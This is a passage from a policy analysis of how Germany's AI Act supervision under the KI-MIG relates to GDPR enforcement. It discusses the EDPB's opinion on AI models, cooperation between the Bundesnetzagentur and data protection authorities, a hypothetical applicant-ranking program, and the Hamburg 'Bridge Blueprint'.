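| A non-commercial association in Hamburg that uses the program | Bundesnetzagentur | Hamburg's commissioner | Hamburg's commissioner |
| A state school in Hamburg that uses a grading program | An authority chosen by Hamburg | Hamburg's commissioner | Hamburg's commissioner |

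The Stuttgart firm would still have two supervisors after the reform, but both would be federal. If the Federal Commissioner had also been put in charge of supervision under the AI Act, the firm would have had only one. The Weizenbaum-Institut found in the government's draft a wish to avoid splitting responsibilities. After the reform, that wish would be a reason for choosing the Federal Commissioner rather than a reason against it.

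The remaining argument against the Federal Commissioner is its lack of experience with product regulation, which the reform would not change. The office might also have to double in size to take over company supervision, which would make it hard to build up a product inspectorate at the same time. The Bundesnetzagentur has already started work. If parliament passes the data protection reform in 2027 as planned, the government could use the first review of the KI-MIG, due soon afterwards, to reconsider whether the two tasks belong together.

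## How should AI Act oversight fit with GDPR enforcement?

In April 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, Brink took a public position on how data protection law applied to ChatGPT. He wrote *Open letter to the US company Open AI* with Rolf Schwartmann, who chaired the data protection association GDD, and Axel Voss, the conservative EPP group's rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament. They asked OpenAI where the training data came from, why it processed what users typed in, who stored those entries and how it meant to finance the service. They also asked whether it anonymised the entries, which in their view reveal as much about a person's mind as search queries do.

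Those are ordinary data protection questions, but the letter also named many interests outside data protection, including intellectual property, jobs, the protection of minors and protection against fake news. A data protection authority can do little about most of these, because the GDPR gives it no power over copyright or the labour market. The AI Act does not protect jobs either. The letter does not propose a supervisor with a wider remit, though its list could be read as an argument for one.

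Italy's data protection authority had just blocked ChatGPT. Brink and colleagues called this premature because the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of how the product worked, and they wrote that supervisors should not act "out of the blue". They wanted to fit the service into existing law instead of banning it across Europe. So Brink wanted the authorities to establish the facts first, but he did not think they had to wait for the AI Act. Companies that used ChatGPT were already responsible for doing so lawfully, and the letter ended by mentioning a possible ban and fines. The Italian ban did produce results, though. OpenAI restored the service there at the end of April 2023, after adding privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

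The letter also returned to Brink's 2021 complaint that software users are held responsible for a product that only its maker understands. The AI Act now addresses this problem at EU level for ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments of July 2026, which make the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising providers whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models, with a few exceptions. No authority Germany could have chosen would therefore have been the main AI Act supervisor of ChatGPT, the product Brink wrote about.

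### The hearing on AI models

The European Data Protection Board held a hearing on 5 November 2024 following a request from the Irish data protection authority. The request arose from Meta's use of data to train AI, according to the notes to the *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"*. Brink reported four questions from the hearing: whether AI models contain personal data, whether a company's legitimate interest can justify the processing, how to weigh that interest and who checks the result, and whether unlawful training "infects" later use. The notes don't include his own answers.

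The EDPB announced its opinion on 18 December 2024. On the first question, it told authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by asking it questions. In the German version of the opinion, the EDPB (2025) held that models trained on personal data do not always meet this standard.

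The Board accepted that a legitimate interest can justify both training and use. The company must show that it has such an interest, that the processing is strictly necessary for it, and that the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. The Board gave a chatbot that helps users and a program that improves cybersecurity as examples of services that might pass this test. The weighing depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, which differs between someone who posted a photo publicly and someone who does not know that the photo is online. If people's rights would otherwise outweigh the company's interest, safeguards such as making it easier to object can sometimes change the result.

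The Board took a middle position on "infection". Unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful, unless the developer has properly anonymised the model first. Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data* lists the situations the Board considered, including one in which a different company uses a model that still contains the data. Any employer that buys a program built on such a model is in this position, so it cannot ignore the developer's breach.

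The opinion therefore left it to the data protection authorities to check the weighing case by case, which answers Brink's question about who does so. In Germany, this means several authorities can reach different results on the same model. The lawyer Schulz (2025), in *KI und Datenschutz*, pointed out that the opinion expressly leaves out the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, automated decisions and data protection impact assessments. An employer that uses a program to rank job applicants needs answers on all of these.

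### How the two laws relate

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two special rules on using personal data to correct bias and to develop AI in sandboxes. In the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), written for a Bundestag hearing in March, the Federal Commissioner (BfDI) added that each law can still influence how authorities interpret the other.

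The AI Act also gives data protection authorities a new source of information. Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, in its 2024 wording, lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems on its list of sensitive uses. They must need it for their own work and inform the market surveillance authority of the request. This helps with the problem in the OpenAI letter, because an authority examining an employer no longer depends on what the employer knows about the program.

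The duty to cooperate comes from a European Court of Justice judgment of 4 July 2023 on a dispute between Meta and Germany's Federal Cartel Office, which had relied on GDPR breaches in a competition case. As the BfDI summarised the judgment, an authority that has to examine data protection law as part of its own work must consult the responsible data protection authority and cooperate loyally with it, even if that authority has not yet opened an investigation. If in doubt, the other authority must find out whether it should wait for a decision, but it may continue if the data protection authority does not answer within a reasonable time.

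The Federal Commissioner concluded that the data protection authority's assessment is decisive. This is convincing for questions of data protection law, although the judgment concerned a competition authority and the Court has not yet applied it to market surveillance under the AI Act. The judgment does not give data protection authorities a veto over everything the Bundesnetzagentur does with an AI system. For example, whether a maker's technical documentation is complete is not a GDPR question.

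### What the Federal Commissioner asked for

In March 2026, the Federal Commissioner mainly asked for a fixed procedure. The government's bill only required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities where a case touches on the latter's responsibilities. She thought this too vague for the two situations where the laws overlap most: when an authority investigates an AI system because it poses a risk, and when a system meets all the requirements of the AI Act but is still dangerous.

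She proposed that the data protection authorities write binding guidelines so that the Bundesnetzagentur could decide simple cases on its own. In complex cases, it would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account. She also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities have the final word on Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which at the time governed the use of sensitive data to correct bias.

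Her proposal would have made simple cases faster. But Germany's many data protection authorities would first have had to agree on the guidelines and then keep them up to date. The guidelines would have covered only data protection law, on which the Court already expects other authorities to consult the specialists. This weakens the objection that the Bundesnetzagentur, which must act independently under the AI Act, should not take instructions from another authority.

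Parliament did not adopt the procedure. The KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, keeps the general duty to involve the data protection authorities and adds some useful details. The authorities must tell each other what measures they intend to take in cases that affect them both. They may exchange personal data and trade secrets when this is strictly necessary, and use what they receive in their own proceedings. In the Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox, the responsible data protection authority assesses whether a developer may reuse personal data. But the law's cooperation rules contain no binding guidelines, no deadline for an answer and no procedure for disagreements.

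The July 2026 amendments set a more ambitious goal. Under a recital in the Council of the EU's text, authorities should avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. The KI-MIG makes such conflicts less likely by requiring the authorities to talk to each other, but if they still disagree, they have to rely on the Court's case law.

### A company that ranks job applicants

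Suppose a private employer in Hamburg buys a program from a firm in Stuttgart to rank applicants. The firm built the program on another company's AI model, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the firm under the AI Act. If the company that made the model sold the hiring program instead, the AI Office would supervise that company, but the Bundesnetzagentur would still supervise the employer.

| Question | Who checks it |
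|---|---|
| Did the maker test the program for bias and document how it works? | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Does a competent person at the employer oversee the program? | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Did the maker have the right to use personal data for training? | Baden-Württemberg's commissioner |
| May the employer run these applications through the program, and did it inform the applicants? | Hamburg's commissioner |
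| May the maker use health data to look for bias? | Baden-Württemberg's commissioner, with consequences for the Bundesnetzagentur's check |
| Does a rejected applicant get a proper explanation? | Bundesnetzagentur under the AI Act, Hamburg's commissioner under the GDPR |

Most differing decisions by these authorities would be compatible, because an employer can break the GDPR even with a program that passes every product check. But the authorities could conflict over health data. To find out whether the program ranks people with disabilities lower, the maker may need information about applicants' health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026, allows the maker to use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The maker must also keep the health data from third parties and delete it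 after correcting the bias. The Bundesnetzagentur might consider tests with synthetic data unreliable and order better ones. If Baden-Württemberg's commissioner considered the same tests sufficient and forbade the use of real health data, the maker could not obey both authorities.

By the Federal Commissioner's reasoning, the commissioner in Stuttgart should decide whether the health data is necessary, because necessity is a condition for an exception in data protection law. The Bundesnetzagentur would then have to work out which tests it can still demand. The KI-MIG expressly gives data protection authorities this role for the sandbox but not for Article 4a, so the maker might have to go to court for an answer. The European Court of Justice would ultimately decide what the two EU laws mean.

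Explanations are less of a problem, since the employer can meet the stricter standard. The AI Act lets a rejected applicant ask what part the program played in the decision, and the KI-MIG provides for a fine of up to €50,000 if the employer fails to explain. The GDPR has its own rules on information about automated decisions and allows far higher fines. The applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, but she would often do better to go to the Hamburg authority, because the GDPR gives complainants stronger rights.

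For now, most of the enforceable rules in this example come from the GDPR. According to the National Law Review, the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties for AI in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Bundesnetzagentur cannot enforce the maker's duties to test and document the program as a high-risk AI system. The consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argued later in 2026 that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI, which is true of this employer today.

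The high-risk duties may also come at an awkward time, because the employer and the maker could get a new data protection supervisor within weeks of those duties taking effect. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* that a spokesperson for the Federal Commissioner considers it feasible to take over the supervision of companies from 2028.

### The Bridge Blueprint

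Four officials from the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, among them Fuchs and Wünschelbaum, tried to prevent such conflicts by interpreting the two laws together. HmbBfDI's *Eine Brücke zwischen DSGVO und KI-VO* (2025) introduced their draft, the "Bridge Blueprint", as a way to use the AI Act's technical requirements to make the GDPR's abstract principles concrete. The officials accepted that the AI Act leaves the GDPR "unaffected" but argued that authorities need not therefore read the GDPR in isolation.

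This would make several things easier in the case of the hiring program. The GDPR allows companies to process only as much data as their purpose requires. The Blueprint counts fairness and accuracy as part of that purpose, so a maker may use a large set of applications if it needs them to find discrimination. It also treats checking whether a system complies with the AI Act as a legitimate interest, even when the system turns out not to be high-risk. An authority weighing that interest against the applicants' rights can start from the applicants' expectation that an AI product on the European market complies with the law.

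The German Federal Bar (Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer), which represents about 166,000 lawyers, largely welcomed the draft. In its *Stellungnahme Nr. 55/2025* (2025), the Bar praised the proposals as practical and quick to apply because they mostly need no new legislation, but it wanted more emphasis on the right to an effective remedy and to a lawyer. This matters to a rejected applicant because a record of how the program ranked applicants is of little use if she cannot challenge the result.

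The Bar also identified two limits. The Blueprint is not binding, so the Bar recommended that legislators endorse its principles, at least in recitals or explanatory notes. It added that interpretation could not extend Article 10(5), which covered only high-risk AI systems, to all others. The second point proved right within eight months, as it took an amendment to let the makers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias. The new Article 4a allows this under the same strict conditions, but expressly creates no duty to look for bias in these cases. The Blueprint had gone further, arguing that the GDPR's own principles could sometimes require a company to process data for the sake of fairness.

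The Blueprint's weakest argument concerns automated decisions. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects, but allows exceptions, including where EU law permits such decisions and protects the people affected. In a passage reprinted by the Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer, the Blueprint finds the necessary protection in the AI Act's rules on human oversight, transparency and logging. Those rules may well be suitable safeguards, but this exception also requires a law that permits the decision. Under recital 63, the AI Act should not be read as a legal basis for processing personal data unless it specifically provides for this. An employer that let a program reject applicants without human involvement could hardly rely on the AI Act alone.

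The data protection authorities as a group did not think interpretation was enough either. In its resolution *DSGVO-Reform* of 12 December 2025, their Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz) saw a need for new data protection rules on developing, training and operating AI. The Council of the EU has been negotiating targeted amendments to the GDPR in 2026. Until the EU adopts them, an employer that follows the Blueprint risks disagreement from its own data protection authority or a court.
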